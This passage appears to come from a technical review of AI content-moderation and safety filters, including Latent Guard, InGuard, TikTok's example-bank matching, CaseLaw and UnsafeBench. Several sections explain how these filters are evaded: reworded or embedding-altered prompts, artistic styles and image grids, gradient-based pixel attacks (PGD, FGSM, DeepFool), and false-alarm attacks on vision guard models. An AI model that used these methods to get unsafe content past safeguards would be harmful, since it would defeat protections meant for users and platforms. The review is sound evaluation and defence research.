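The altered prompts were a grey-box test at most. The simulated attacker knew the text encoder, could replace only the words that named the concept, and wasn't trying to defeat Latent Guard itself. The replacement had to keep the encoder's output close to the original, or the generator would draw something else. Latent Guard reads the same output, so some of the signal it needs remained. The supplement to *Latent Guard* reports similar accuracy, from 80.1% to 87.0%, on prompts from three other attack methods, which all also work through CLIP's embedding space. It warns that the published weights could help someone target Latent Guard directly, but doesn't test such an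 attack. Results also depend on the encoder. Accuracy on altered prompts for the training concepts fell from 82.9% to 70.2% with a layer trained for Stable Diffusion 2.1's encoder.

An "unsafe" prompt in these tests doesn't always lead to an unsafe image. When the researchers generated images from the prompts, two image classifiers flagged 23.2% of the images from prompts that named a concept, 22.3% from reworded prompts and 22.1% from altered ones. The classifiers were built for photographs, so they may have missed some unsafe images. The similar rates suggest that the changes didn't make the prompts less harmful.

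### Tests by other researchers

Latent Guard has done worse in other researchers' tests. *Harnessing Hyperbolic Geometry for Harmful Prompt Detection and Sanitization* (2026), which introduces a rival detector based on hyperbolic embeddings, reports that Latent Guard caught 52% of the unsafe prompts in the ViSU collection. It caught only 18% after the researchers altered these prompts to get past a word filter, though it caught 80% of the altered prompts in another collection. It also flagged 16% of ordinary photo captions, which is a serious problem for a service where nearly all prompts are harmless.

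In *Seeing It Before It Happens*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested Latent Guard on 647 unsafe prompts and 647 photo captions. It classified 57.3% of them correctly, and 61.3% in a similar test with altered prompts. The choice of threshold doesn't explain these results, because catching 95% of the unsafe prompts in the first test would have meant flagging 86% of the captions.

Both teams compared Latent Guard with their own detectors, and Yang and colleagues trained theirs on prompts from the same two collections they used for testing. Latent Guard's developers trained it on short captions written by a language model, which they acknowledge may differ from real prompts. When they tested it on outside collections, they also tuned the threshold separately for each one, which an operator can't do for prompts that haven't arrived yet. The 83% for reworded and altered prompts is therefore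 best read as what the method can do on prompts similar to its training data.

### How changes in wording move the score

The smallest edit to a prompt changes a whole character or word, so the embedding jumps to a new point, while an image's embedding can shift gradually. Instead of using a perturbation budget, researchers can limit how many words change or require the new prompt to keep its meaning, but a person or another model then has to judge whether the meaning is the same. The altered prompt doesn't have to look natural, as long as it makes the generator draw what the attacker wants.

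A single word can also turn an unsafe request into a safe one while the embedding barely moves. Kim, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *Safe-Embed*, measured this with 11 sentence encoders, which turn a whole sentence into one embedding. They used 250 pairs of questions to a chatbot, each with an unsafe question and a similar safe one. Some encoders give even unrelated sentences high similarities, so the researchers rescaled the cosine $s$ using the average $m$ for random pairs:

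$$s_{\text{norm}}=\frac{s-m}{1-m}$$

On this scale, 0 means no more alike than two random prompts, and 1 means that the embeddings point the same way. The averages over all 11 encoders varied with the kind of difference:

| What separates the safe question from the unsafe one | Rescaled similarity |
|---|---|
| Asking for a historical fact or for a justification of a crime | 0.637 |
| Asking about an act in a video game or in real life | 0.592 |
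| A harmless or a human target, such as gutting a fish or a person | 0.486 |
| A word with a harmless and a harmful meaning | 0.419 |
| Figurative or literal use of a violent word | 0.359 |

The encoders captured a question's topic well but often missed the detail that decided whether the question was acceptable. For instance, they had trouble distinguishing a question about why Hitler attacked Poland from one about why he was right to do so.

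For a second test, Kim and colleagues took 939 unsafe questions, had GPT-4 write five safe versions of each by changing a small part, and kept the version closest to the original. The average rescaled similarity ranged from 0.571 for the best encoder to 0.732 for the worst. The smallest version of Sentence-T5 averaged 0.682. Random pairs have a cosine of 0.721 with this encoder, so the safe versions had an ordinary cosine of about 0.91 with the unsafe originals. A filter that stored those originals as prototypes would need a threshold above 0.91 to pass a typical safe version, and it would then miss every unsafe rewording that scored below that threshold.

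Image prompts may behave differently from these short English questions. GPT-4 also sometimes changed more than a word or two, such as when it turned a question about causing pain into one about helping someone in pain, so questions that differ by only one word may lie even closer together. Latent Guard's training addresses this problem by using pairs of safe and unsafe prompts of the same kind. Liu and colleagues found that safe and unsafe prompts were mixed together in a plot of CLIP's text embeddings but clearly separated after the new layer.

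The opposite error occurs when the wording is far from every listed concept but the generator produces the content anyway. A prompt for a large grey animal with a trunk will probably produce an elephant, although the word never appears. Latent Guard can catch some rewordings, as its results on synonyms show, but an indirect description may share no token with a synonym either. Broad categories make this error more likely. For each unsafe question, Kim and colleagues looked up the ten most similar ones and counted how many belonged to the same category. The share was lowest for disinformation, which includes rumours, fake news articles and spam, so a few prototypes are unlikely to cover that category.

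*Disciplined Diffusion* (2026) states that small changes in wording can bring a prompt's similarity score below the threshold while its harmful intent remains. Yang and colleagues plotted one set of altered prompts and found that their text embeddings had moved away from those of the plain versions, but that the two sets still overlapped in the signals inside the image generator. They therefore propose checking those signals during generation.

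### InGuard: learning from the generator's own embeddings

Stable Diffusion 1.5 uses CLIP's fairly small text encoder, but several newer generators use language models with billions of parameters. *InGuard* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a report from Alibaba, uses this extra capacity to classify prompts for safety. Its classifier averages the generator's token embeddings and passes the result to a small neural network, which grades pornography and gore from 0 to 5 and detects five copyrighted characters. The network learned these categories from labelled prompts, so it needs no concept list.

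On 10,000 test prompts for each of five generators, the classifier graded pornography correctly for 93.0% to 93.8% of prompts, compared with 90.7% for the better of two separate text classifiers. It graded gore correctly for 95.2% to 95.8%, compared with 93.7%. It raised false alarms on 3.8% to 6.6% of harmless prompts, compared with 8.0%. The classifier has at most 15.8 million parameters because it reuses work that the generator already has to do. The better separate classifier has 282 million.

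These scores aren't comparable with Latent Guard's. Wang and colleagues made their training and test prompts with the same procedure, though from different source images, and a learned classifier tends to do well under those conditions. Liu and colleagues trained a plain safe-or-unsafe classifier with Latent Guard's architecture, and it did worse than the concept list on unfamiliar collections, with 73.7% against 79.4% on Unsafe Diffusion. InGuard's classifier would need new labels and further training to cover hate or privacy, which it currently leaves out, while an operator of Latent Guard could start by adding a few phrases to the concept list.

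The InGuard report also shows that a prompt classifier can be right about the text but wrong about the image. The classifier flagged between 35% and 47% of the requests that would have produced a safe image. Many of these prompts had risky wording, but the generator drew something acceptable. Conversely, up to 3.2% of the images from prompts labelled as free of gore contained gore, according to the model that labelled them.

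InGuard therefore blocks only the most serious flagged prompts. It alters the embeddings of the others to steer the generator towards a safe image, and checks the image about halfway through generation. Between 97.9% and 98.8% of all requests ended safely, counting blocked requests as safe. A conventional pair of prompt and image classifiers reached 97.0% to 98.8%, but it blocked 9.3% to 10.6% of harmless requests, while InGuard blocked or visibly changed only 2.6% to 4.5%. That comparison leaves out prompts labelled risky whose images would have been safe, and a prompt classifier causes much of its unnecessary interference on those prompts. Wang and colleagues didn't test the prompt classifier against adversarial rewriting, which they leave for future work.

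## TikTok's matching of new content against known examples

Latent Guard's concepts are words, so its operator has to name what to block. Video platforms also face harmful trends that have no name yet, such as a dangerous stunt that users have begun to copy. A moderator who has seen a few of these videos will recognise the next one but may struggle to describe them in a phrase.

*Embedding-based Retrieval in Multimodal Content Moderation* (Liang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes how TikTok uses actual videos, called seeds, as safety prototypes. (This is a different Liang from the first author of *Mind the Gap*.) The system compares newly published videos with a bank of seeds and runs alongside TikTok's ordinary classifiers. *Class-RAG* (2024) had already described a moderation system that retrieves from a library of 3,484 safe and 3,566 unsafe examples, although the TikTok researchers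 believe they were the first to use this kind of retrieval for moderation. Class-RAG gives the retrieved examples to a language model, which makes the decision, while TikTok's system acts directly on the similarity score.

### An encoder trained on moderation labels

CLIP learns from captions, which rarely indicate whether a video breaks a rule. TikTok therefore trained its own encoders on 430 million videos, 230 million of which had detailed labels such as the title of a specific risk. Training started from CLIP's image encoder and an existing text encoder, and took 20 days on 32 graphics cards. One version of the encoder uses only the video's frames, while the other combines the frames and the video's text into a single embedding.

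The training method is supervised contrastive learning. CLIP's loss treats an image and its own caption as the only match. Here, a video matches an altered copy of itself and every other video in the batch with the same label:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_{i}\sum_{m\in P_i}\frac{\log q_{im}}{|P_i|},\qquad q_{im}=\frac{e^{x_i\cdot x_m/\tau}}{\sum_{k\neq i}e^{x_i\cdot x_k/\tau}}$$

Here, $x_i$ is the embedding of video $i$, $P_i$ is the set of its matches, $|P_i|$ is the number of matches, and $\tau$ is the temperature. The fractions $q_{im}$ for one video share a denominator, so their sum can't exceed 1. If a video has three matches, the loss is lowest when each fraction is one third, meaning all three are equally similar to the video and everything else is far away. Training gathers videos with the same label into a compact group, even if they look different, and separates similar-looking videos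 with different labels.

Liang and colleagues compared this encoder with three others trained on the same data. For each of four moderation tasks, they measured the share of the 200 most similar videos that were relevant. TikTok's encoder scored 69% to 89%, and CLIP scored 9% to 56%. MoCo, a method that matches altered copies of the same video without using labels, scored 65% to 82%. An ordinary classification network trained on the labels came within four percentage points of TikTok's encoder on every task, so most of the benefit of the labels doesn't seem to depend on the contrastive loss.

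### From seeds to decisions

TikTok finds seeds in three ways. A clustering algorithm looks for dense groups of videos in the embedding space, since videos in a trend tend to resemble one another. Moderators add examples they notice through user reports. The system also measures the recent precision of candidate seeds and uses those that exceed a set level. If a seed retrieved $n$ videos and $r$ of them were relevant, its precision is $r/n$. A hypothetical seed that retrieved 50 videos, 46 of them relevant, would have a precision of 92%.

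This check assumes that a seed will do as well tomorrow as it did last week, so a feedback loop keeps measuring the precision of the top matches and adjusts the seeds and thresholds. But precision doesn't measure missed detections. A seed that retrieves only near-copies of itself can have perfect precision while missing the rest of the trend, so the moderators' additions are important.

In the offline tests, a new video's risk score is its cosine similarity to the closest seed. The live system has several thresholds for actions such as sending the video to a reviewer, restricting it or escalating the case. The paper doesn't publish their values. In a general account of its moderation, TikTok says its automated systems remove a video when they are highly confident of a violation and otherwise pass it to the safety teams.

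The choice of threshold for automatic removal affects many users. Gatchalian (2025) reports in *How TikTok balances AI, human moderation to protect users* that TikTok flagged 1.6 million videos a day and removed 85% of them automatically. If 1% of those removals were mistaken, that would be 13,600 videos a day. These figures cover all of TikTok's automated moderation, not just seed matching.

### Offline and online results

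For the offline test, Liang and colleagues collected 25 trends with 200 to 20,000 videos each and added between one and 50 random harmless videos for every video in the trend. They used a random 5% of each trend as seeds. The baseline was a multimodal classifier with similar pretraining and fine-tuning.

| Method | PR-AUC | ROC-AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | 0.350 | 0.853 | 0.405 |
| Seed matching, frames only | 0.892 | 0.962 | 0.869 |
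| Seed matching, frames and text | 0.955 | 0.996 | 0.945 |

ROC-AUC is the measure called AUC in the section on Latent Guard. PR-AUC summarises precision across all levels of recall, which is the share of violating videos that the system finds. It is more sensitive than ROC-AUC to over-flagging when violations are rare. F1 combines precision and recall at one threshold.

The comparison gives seed matching a large advantage, because it had examples of every trend and the classifier had none. For the largest trends, 5% amounted to about 1,000 seeds. The test reflects the day a trend appears, before the deployed classifier could learn it. It doesn't show that matching beats training on the same examples. A fairer test would have fitted a small classifier to the seeds' embeddings, which also takes little time. Adding seeds improved the results up to about 10% of a trend, but helped little beyond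 that.

On the live platform, adding seed matching raised the number of moderation actions by 10.32% without a significant change in other, unnamed key metrics. The researchers also checked 486 videos across three trends by hand. Seed matching found between 95.8% and 100% of each trend's videos, or about 478 in total, while the classifier found seven.

These recall figures come without precision figures, so they don't show how many harmless videos the system also flagged. The paper also doesn't explain how the researchers found the 486 videos. If many came from the matching system's own results, the true recall is lower, because the total leaves out videos that nobody found.

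### Why a platform would keep an example bank

The design's main advantage is that a platform can cover a new trend by adding examples. According to Liang and colleagues, this takes less than a day, compared with an average of five days to update a classifier, and cuts the cost of handling trends by over 80%. Product staff can add examples without engineers, without defining a new category or finding words for the trend, and can undo a mistake by deleting an example. For content that spreads within hours, saving four days may matter more than a few points of accuracy.

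The saving depends on an encoder that already groups videos usefully, and the paper doesn't say whether its cost figure includes training one. Adding seeds won't help much if a new trend differs from everything in the training data in a way the encoder ignores.

The researchers also claim that matching makes decisions easier to interpret, but they report no measurement of this. A reviewer can at least compare the flagged video with the seed it matched, whereas Stable Diffusion's filter returned only a yes or no. The score doesn't show which shared feature produced the match, so the reviewer still has to judge whether that feature is the harmful one.

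### Changing policies and small differences

Piao and colleagues doubt that either fixed categories or similarity scores can keep up with content policies. They object to the cost of retraining classifiers, and they argue that CLIP-style matching relies on "coarse text embeddings" and lacks the world knowledge and reasoning that nuanced decisions require. They want a VLM to read the policy along with the image.

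Part of their evidence concerns which kinds of harm each system covers. On UnsafeBench, an image collection described in the next section, their guard model scored 72.2 across nine categories of harm. They could list a score for Stable Diffusion's filter only on sexual content, where it scored 78.5 and their model scored 89.0.

For a harder test, they edited unsafe images to change only the offending part, for example by turning a weapon into a camera. They judged 62 pairs of original and edited images under the five policies mentioned earlier, which Google's Gemini had written. A VLM fine-tuned on the most permissive policy called every image safe and scored zero on the other four policies. With the best version of their own training method, the VLM averaged 49.4 out of 100, only slightly above the 48.7 it averaged without that training.

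None of these experiments included an example bank like TikTok's, where the prototypes are videos and staff can add a trend without defining a category. The objection still applies to the encoder. It is trained to group videos with the same risk label together, but a new policy may allow some of those videos and ban others. Changing the seeds can separate the allowed videos from the banned ones only if their embeddings still differ enough.

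Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CaseLaw*, tested a policy change of this kind at Xiaohongshu, a Chinese social media company. Their data were 50,000 posts graded for hostility between men and women. The new policy exempted some posts, such as factual accounts of one individual, and changed the labels of 10,000. Their system retrieves the 16 most similar cases from a bank of 40,000. Each case votes for its own label $y_i$ if its similarity reaches its own threshold $t_i$, and the label with the most votes wins:

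$$\hat y=\arg\max_{\ell}\,\bigl|\{i\in N_{16}(x):\cos(x,e_i)\ge t_i,\;y_i=\ell\}\bigr|$$

Here $x$ is the embedding of the new post, $e_i$ is that of case $i$, and $N_{16}(x)$ is the set of retrieved cases. After the policy change, the researchers updated the labels in the bank and left the encoder unchanged. The table gives average precision and recall in percent.

| Method | Old policy | New policy |
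|---|---|---|
| CaseLaw | 84.6 / 83.9 | 82.9 / 82.8 |
| Class-RAG | 79.5 / 78.6 | 66.0 / 66.1 |
| Fine-tuned language model | 77.2 / 76.6 | 65.1 / 65.6 |

CaseLaw's small decline is good evidence that a bank can follow a changed policy. But Class-RAG also had an editable library and lost about 13 points, so editable examples aren't enough. The test also favoured CaseLaw, because moderators had labelled every post under both policies. On a live platform, they would first have to find the affected cases and would probably miss some. The company was also testing its own system, mostly in one area of policy.

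Another experiment by Lu and colleagues supports the complaint about coarse embeddings. When they embedded the posts directly, precision and recall were 65% to 69%. Both rose to 85% to 88% when a separate model first extracted each post's suspicious passages, main claim, topic and style. They trained that model on 100,000 annotated posts but didn't need to retrain it when the policy changed.

The bank's size and makeup also affect performance. Average F1 rose from 64.0 with 1,000 cases to 83.8 with 40,000, but fell to 69.3 when the most common label had eight times as many cases as the rarest, and to 69.5 when three quarters of the cases had near-duplicates. Duplicates would do less harm under TikTok's rule, because a second copy of a seed barely changes the highest similarity. But one wrong seed is enough to flag a harmless video under that rule, while in CaseLaw other cases can outvote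 a wrong one.

In the independent study *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) selected 1,000 posts from the social network Bluesky that its moderation had left alone but that most resembled posts it had labelled. They judged 34.6% of these posts unsafe, compared with 2.7% of random posts. Similarity was therefore a good way to find likely violations, but automatically flagging the selected posts would have caught nearly two harmless posts for every harmful one. The researchers used a general measure of similarity, without TikTok's specialised encoder or tuned thresholds, so TikTok's error rate may be much lower.

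The same study supports giving a VLM the written policy. With Bluesky's full policy, the best VLM reached an F1 of 0.60 on random posts, and with past decisions as examples it reached 0.59. The examples made one open VLM about 6.5 times slower because it had to process them all with every post. TikTok's bank avoids this slowdown by storing each example as a vector. Llama Guard, a guard model trained on fixed categories, scored 0.24 when Majumdar and colleagues gave it Bluesky's policy, while the general model it was built from scored 0.44. A platform could use a bank to find candidates with little compute and a VLM or a person to decide the close cases.

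### No test of deliberate evasion

Liang and colleagues report results for new videos in existing trends, but not for videos deliberately altered to avoid a match. Training on altered copies may help the encoder tolerate ordinary edits, but the paper doesn't measure this. Lu and colleagues don't test evasion of CaseLaw.

TikTok's encoder and seeds aren't public, so an outsider knows less about the system than someone attacking a filter built on CLIP. But users can still post altered versions of a video and see which ones stay up. If moderators find one that got through, they can add it to the bank within a day, which limits how long it works. The encoder determines how well nearest-neighbour matching resists such alterations, as the section on adversarially trained encoders explains.

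## UnsafeBench: how small image changes defeat image filters

Many image filters are public, unlike TikTok's system, so outsiders can test how well they handle deliberately altered images. *UnsafeBench* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2024) compared eight classifiers on about 10,000 labelled images, then attacked seven of them with small changes to the pixels. At a perturbation budget of 0.01, which people can hardly see, the strongest attack made Stable Diffusion's filter misclassify every tested image it had previously classified correctly.

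### The images and the classifiers

Qu and colleagues used 158 keywords to search for real images in LAION-5B and AI-generated ones in Lexica, an online gallery of mostly Stable Diffusion images. Three of the researchers labelled the results and discarded those they couldn't judge. This left 6,098 safe and 4,048 unsafe images, about half of them AI-generated.

The 11 categories follow OpenAI's content policy for DALL·E: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking content, illegal activity, deception, politics, health and spam. The policy covered even pictures of politicians and ballot boxes, so a classifier can be marked wrong for passing images that many services would allow. The labellers' agreement was only 0.47 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so some apparent errors may come from the labels.

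Qu and colleagues call five of the classifiers conventional. Four of these use CLIP embeddings: Stable Diffusion's filter, Q16, the LAION detector and MultiHeaded, which has a separate linear classifier for each of five categories. The fifth, NudeNet, is a nudity detector trained from scratch on about 160,000 images. The other three are VLMs: the open models LLaVA and InstructBLIP, and OpenAI's commercial GPT-4V. The researchers gave each VLM three differently worded instructions, had a small language model label each reply safe or unsafe, and used the majority label.

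### Q16's two learned prototypes

Q16 covers nine of the 11 categories with only two prototypes. Schramowski, Tauchmann and Kersting (2022), in *Can Machines Help Us Answering Question 16 in Datasheets*, built it to help people document image datasets. Question 16 is whether a dataset contains anything that might offend, insult, threaten or cause anxiety.

They started with one sentence for negative images and one for positive images, and embedded both with CLIP's text encoder. Training then adjusted the two embeddings directly and left the encoders unchanged. If $u$ is the negative prototype, $v$ the positive one and $x$ the image's embedding, the classifier's probability that the image is inappropriate is

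$$P(\text{inappropriate})=\frac{e^{\cos(x,u)}}{e^{\cos(x,u)}+e^{\cos(x,v)}}$$

This is above one half exactly when $\cos(x,u)$ exceeds $\cos(x,v)$. Q16 therefore compares an unsafe prototype with a safe one, as in the first section, with a threshold of zero. After training, the prototypes no longer have to match any sentence a person could write.

The training images came from a collection that 2,716 people had rated from morally bad to morally good. Accuracy passed 90% with only 60 training images and reached 96.3% with the full training set. Schramowski and colleagues used only the 962 images with low ratings and the 712 with high ones, leaving out everything in between. These accuracy figures therefore don't cover the unclear cases, which a filter for real uploads also has to judge.

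The researchers applied Q16 to the 1.33 million photographs in ImageNet, and it flagged 40,501, or about 3%. Gas masks, guillotines and revolvers were the most common objects in the flagged images. The researchers had set Q16 to flag anything possibly inappropriate, and they advised dataset makers to review the flagged images instead of deleting them automatically. Many later studies nevertheless use Q16 to check automatically whether image generators produce unsafe pictures.

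### Accuracy before any attack

GPT-4V had the best overall F1 score, 0.709, compared with 0.559 for InstructBLIP and 0.549 for LLaVA. The conventional classifiers have no overall score because none covers all the categories. Sexual content is the category that most of them share:

| Classifier | F1, real images | F1, AI-generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's filter | 0.833 | 0.727 |
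| LAION detector | 0.783 | 0.678 |
| NudeNet | 0.650 | 0.596 |
| MultiHeaded | 0.692 | 0.815 |
| LLaVA | 0.674 | 0.866 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.796 | 0.757 |
| GPT-4V | 0.866 | 0.827 |

Stable Diffusion's filter did worse on AI-generated images, the only kind it has to check in normal use, than on real ones. The LAION detector and NudeNet also did worse on AI-generated images, probably because their training images were real. MultiHeaded, which was trained on 800 AI-generated images, did better on AI-generated images than on real ones.

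Qu and colleagues noticed that the classifiers often missed nudity in an artistic style, as well as pictures made up of a grid of smaller ones. To test this, they took 17 real unsafe images and made versions with increasingly strong painting effects or finer grids. The LAION detector, NudeNet and Q16 generally missed more images as the effects grew stronger. The sample is small, but it shows that a change of style can get the same content past a filter.

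Hate was much harder to detect. Q16 had the best F1 score, at 0.533, and GPT-4V reached only 0.423. F1 is calculated from the correct flags $TP$, the false flags $FP$ and the misses $FN$:

$$F_1=\frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP+FP+FN}$$

The category contains 160 hateful and 830 safe images. GPT-4V missed 14.4% of the hateful images and wrongly flagged 42.5% of the safe ones, or about 137 correct flags and 353 false ones. Q16 missed 30.6% and wrongly flagged 16.6%, or about 111 correct flags and 138 false ones. GPT-4V's low score therefore comes mainly from wrongly flagging safe images, and it might still suit a service whose priority is to avoid missing hateful ones. Both classifiers missed some well-known symbols, including swastika tattoos and an anti-Semitic meme.

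GPT-4V was also slow and expensive in 2024, when classifying 1,000 images took about 50 minutes and $20. Researchers often ran Q16 and NudeNet together instead, counting an image as unsafe if either flagged it. This combination had an F1 of 0.665 on the categories it covers.

More recent tests show similar gaps in coverage. In *When Understanding Becomes a Risk* (2026), Stable Diffusion's filter matched human labels on 59.0% of 400 generated images, while a hosted moderation service matched them on 89.2%. *Going PLACES* (2026) reports that ShieldGemma 2, a newer guard model that scores only three kinds of harm, passed 55.5% of the images that participants identified as harmful.

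The choice of classifier can therefore change a study's results. *No Safe Dose* (2026) used four classifiers to measure how often image generators produced unsafe pictures. For one generator, the rate ranged from 9.2% to 19.3% depending on the classifier. Among the main generators, all four classifiers ranked the same one safest, so such rates are more reliable for comparing generators than as absolute figures.

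### Why tiny changes add up

An image consists of many thousands of pixel values, and each has a small influence on the risk score. Let $m(X)$ be the margin of image $X$, and let $g_i$ be the rate at which the margin changes when pixel value $i$ increases. The list of all these rates is the gradient $g$. For a small change $\delta$, the new margin is approximately

$$m(X+\delta)\approx m(X)+\sum_{i=1}^{d} g_i\,\delta_i$$

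where $d$ is the number of pixel values. Researchers call this a first-order approximation because it treats the margin as a straight-line function of the pixels near $X$.

Suppose first that each pixel value moves up or down by $\varepsilon$ at random. Most of the effects cancel out. Their sum is zero on average, and because the changes are independent, their variances add up to $\varepsilon^2\sum_i g_i^2$. The typical effect is the square root of this:

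$$\text{random:}\quad \varepsilon\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i g_i^2}=\varepsilon\,\|g\|_2$$

An attacker who knows the gradient can choose every change so that it pushes the margin in the same direction. Nothing cancels out, and each pixel value contributes $\varepsilon|g_i|$:

$$\text{aligned:}\quad \varepsilon\textstyle\sum_i |g_i|=\varepsilon\,\|g\|_1$$

If all the entries of the gradient have the same size $c$, the aligned change has an effect of $\varepsilon dc$ and the random one $\varepsilon\sqrt d\,c$, so the aligned effect is $\sqrt d$ times larger. That factor is 2 for four pixel values and about 388 for a CLIP encoder that reads images of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours, which has 150,528 inputs.

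Take an image that a filter flags with a margin of 0.02. With a budget of 0.01, an aligned change can cancel this margin if the average size of the gradient's entries is

$$\frac{0.02}{0.01\times150{,}528}\approx0.0000133$$

At this rate, moving one pixel value across its whole range from 0 to 1 would change the margin by only about 1/75,000. Randomly changing every value by 0.01 would typically move the margin by 0.00005, far too little to matter. Real gradients have unequal entries, which reduces the ratio, but it would still be about 39 if only 1% of the pixel values had any influence and they all had equal influence.

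*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced this explanation and noted that it applies even to a simple linear classifier. It suggested that an attack's effect grows in proportion to the number of inputs, $d$. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues extended the explanation to deep networks in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018). They argued that the effect grows with $\sqrt d$ instead, because networks with more inputs usually start with smaller weights. Their proof covers networks before training, but in their experiments the pattern persisted after ordinary training.

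In *Robustness of classifiers*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) proved a similar result for random noise. To change a decision, the noise has to be roughly $\sqrt d$ times as large as the smallest adversarial change, provided the boundary between the classes is nearly flat. They measured changes by their length as vectors, so their result applies to a slightly different perturbation budget. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) derives a ratio of at least 15 for a linear classifier with 2,500 inputs.

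Studies disagree about how well the straight-line assumption holds. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found that networks depart considerably from a straight line even within small changes, and more so in an adversarial direction than in a random one. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues, however, found that first-order predictions closely matched their experiments. The figure of 388 helps explain why random and aligned changes differ so much, but it isn't an exact prediction for any real classifier.

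### Results with a budget of 0.01

Qu and colleagues tested random Gaussian noise and three white-box attacks. FGSM computes the gradient once, PGD recomputes it many times, and DeepFool looks for a short path to the decision boundary. For each classifier, they used samples of 500 images that it had originally classified correctly, so robust accuracy would be 1 if the changes had no effect. The table shows the results for real images:

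| Classifier | Noise | FGSM | PGD | DeepFool | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion's filter | 1.000 | 0.603 | 0.000 | 0.047 | 0.413 |
| Q16 | 1.000 | 0.497 | 0.002 | 0.170 | 0.417 |
| LAION detector | 0.999 | 0.603 | 0.001 | 0.423 | 0.507 |
| MultiHeaded | 1.000 | 0.707 | 0.001 | 0.321 | 0.507 |
| NudeNet | 1.000 | 0.105 | 0.000 | 0.092 | 0.299 |
| LLaVA | 0.945 | 0.784 | 0.712 | 0.458 | 0.725 |
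| InstructBLIP | 0.995 | 0.621 | 0.472 | 0.163 | 0.563 |

As predicted, noise changed almost none of the conventional classifiers' decisions, while PGD changed nearly all of them with the same budget. The straight-line approximation has limits, however. If the margin followed a straight line, FGSM would find the best attack by computing the gradient once, but it left 60.3% of the filter's decisions intact, while PGD left none.

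The averages in the last column make the classifiers look safer than they are, because random noise contributes about 0.25 to nearly every one. A classifier that failed under all three attacks would still score about 0.25. Stable Diffusion's filter averages 0.413, but an attacker who can use PGD has no reason to try anything weaker. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) recommends counting only the images that the classifier gets right under every attack.

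This count can be much lower than the result for any single attack. If three attacks each defeat a different third of the images, each leaves a robust accuracy of 0.67, but together they leave zero. *New CleverHans Feature* (2018) warns that listing attacks separately can make a model look safer than it is. For LLaVA, the share of images that survived every attack can't exceed 0.458, the result for DeepFool. It could be zero, because the failure rates in the four columns add up to more than 100%.

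Because NudeNet had the lowest average robustness, Qu and colleagues concluded that pretrained models such as CLIP make a classifier more robust. But pretraining seems to have helped mainly against the weaker attacks. Under PGD, the four CLIP-based classifiers kept at most 0.2% of their decisions, and NudeNet kept none.

AI-generated images were usually easier to attack. For Stable Diffusion's filter, robust accuracy under FGSM fell from 0.603 on real images to 0.353 on AI-generated ones. To first order, the budget needed to change a decision is

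$$\varepsilon^*\approx\frac{|m(X)|}{\|g\|_1}$$

An image is therefore easier to attack if its margin is small or the score is sensitive to its pixels. Qu and colleagues found signs of both in AI-generated images. The classifiers tended to be less confident about these images, and the same budget increased the classifiers' loss more than for other images.

The pixel budget limits the changes researchers test, but a real attacker can exceed it. Someone uploading a prohibited picture may accept visible changes as long as people can still recognise the content. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that pixel budgets don't match real threats perfectly, but argue that a classifier that fails within a small budget will almost certainly fail under more realistic conditions.

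### Were the VLMs really harder to fool?

Under PGD, LLaVA kept 71.2% of its correct decisions and InstructBLIP kept 47.2%. Qu and colleagues concluded that VLMs are more resilient than conventional classifiers, but the comparison is less clear because the attacks on the two groups had different aims.

For conventional classifiers, the attack directly targeted the score they produce. A VLM produces text, so the attack tried to make it give a chosen reply, such as "unsafe" for a safe image, and the separate language model judged whether the decision had changed. Many other replies would also have counted as a change, but the attack wasn't designed to produce them. Targeting one reply instead of a score may have made the VLMs appear harder to fool.

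LLaVA's results also suggest that PGD wasn't run at full strength. PGD was the most effective attack on every conventional classifier, but LLaVA scored 0.712 under PGD and only 0.458 under DeepFool. Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps to check whether an attack would succeed more often. Qu and colleagues allowed up to 100 steps for every classifier, which may have been enough for a small network on top of CLIP but too few for a model with 7 billion parameters. LLaVA was also the classifier most affected by random noise, which changed 5.5% of its decisions.

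Qu and colleagues then fine-tuned LLaVA on 80% of their images and called the result PerspectiveVision. On the remaining images, its F1 was 0.844, slightly below the 0.859 of small networks trained on CLIP embeddings. On five outside collections, it beat those networks, with an average score of 0.815 to their 0.703. (These are plain averages of the scores listed in the paper, which reports averages of 0.836 and 0.752.) Learned text prototypes of the kind Q16 uses averaged 0.802, close to PerspectiveVision, with a much smaller model.

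PerspectiveVision's robust accuracy under PGD was 0.926 on the UnsafeBench test images and 0.886 on an outside collection of AI-generated ones. Both are well above LLaVA's 0.712, even though the fine-tuning didn't include adversarial training, in which a model learns from deliberately altered images. The improvement is surprising because Simon-Gabriel and colleagues had found that long training could raise accuracy while severely reducing robustness.

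Fine-tuning may have increased the margins so that a budget of 0.01 is no longer enough for most images. Or it may have made the gradient less useful to the attacker without making the decisions more stable. Carlini and colleagues call this gradient masking. They recommend checking for it with attacks that don't use gradients, and increasing the budget until an attack always succeeds. Qu and colleagues tested PerspectiveVision only with the original attacks and budget, so the cause of the improvement is unclear.

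### Harmless images that guard models flagged

PerspectiveVision is in effect a guard model. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* (Shi, Yin and colleagues, August 2026) tested four other guard models. The researchers altered 100 harmless photographs from each of two collections to trigger a false alarm. The attacker had white-box access to the guard model but didn't know what text a user would later submit with the picture.

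The table shows the percentage of altered photographs each model flagged when the photographs came with realistic user requests. Each range covers the two collections.

| Guard model | Budget 8/255 | Budget 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 Vision | 78.4–80.5 | 82.8–84.3 |
| LLaVA-Guard | 74.0–77.5 | 78.7–79.2 |
| Qwen-Guard | 78.4–80.6 | 83.2–85.9 |
| ShieldVLM | 70.4–72.8 | 75.6–77.2 |

Before the changes, the models flagged at most 0.4% of the same photographs. Each collection had only 100 photographs, so the percentages could be off by several points, but specialised safety training clearly did not protect these models from a determined white-box attacker.

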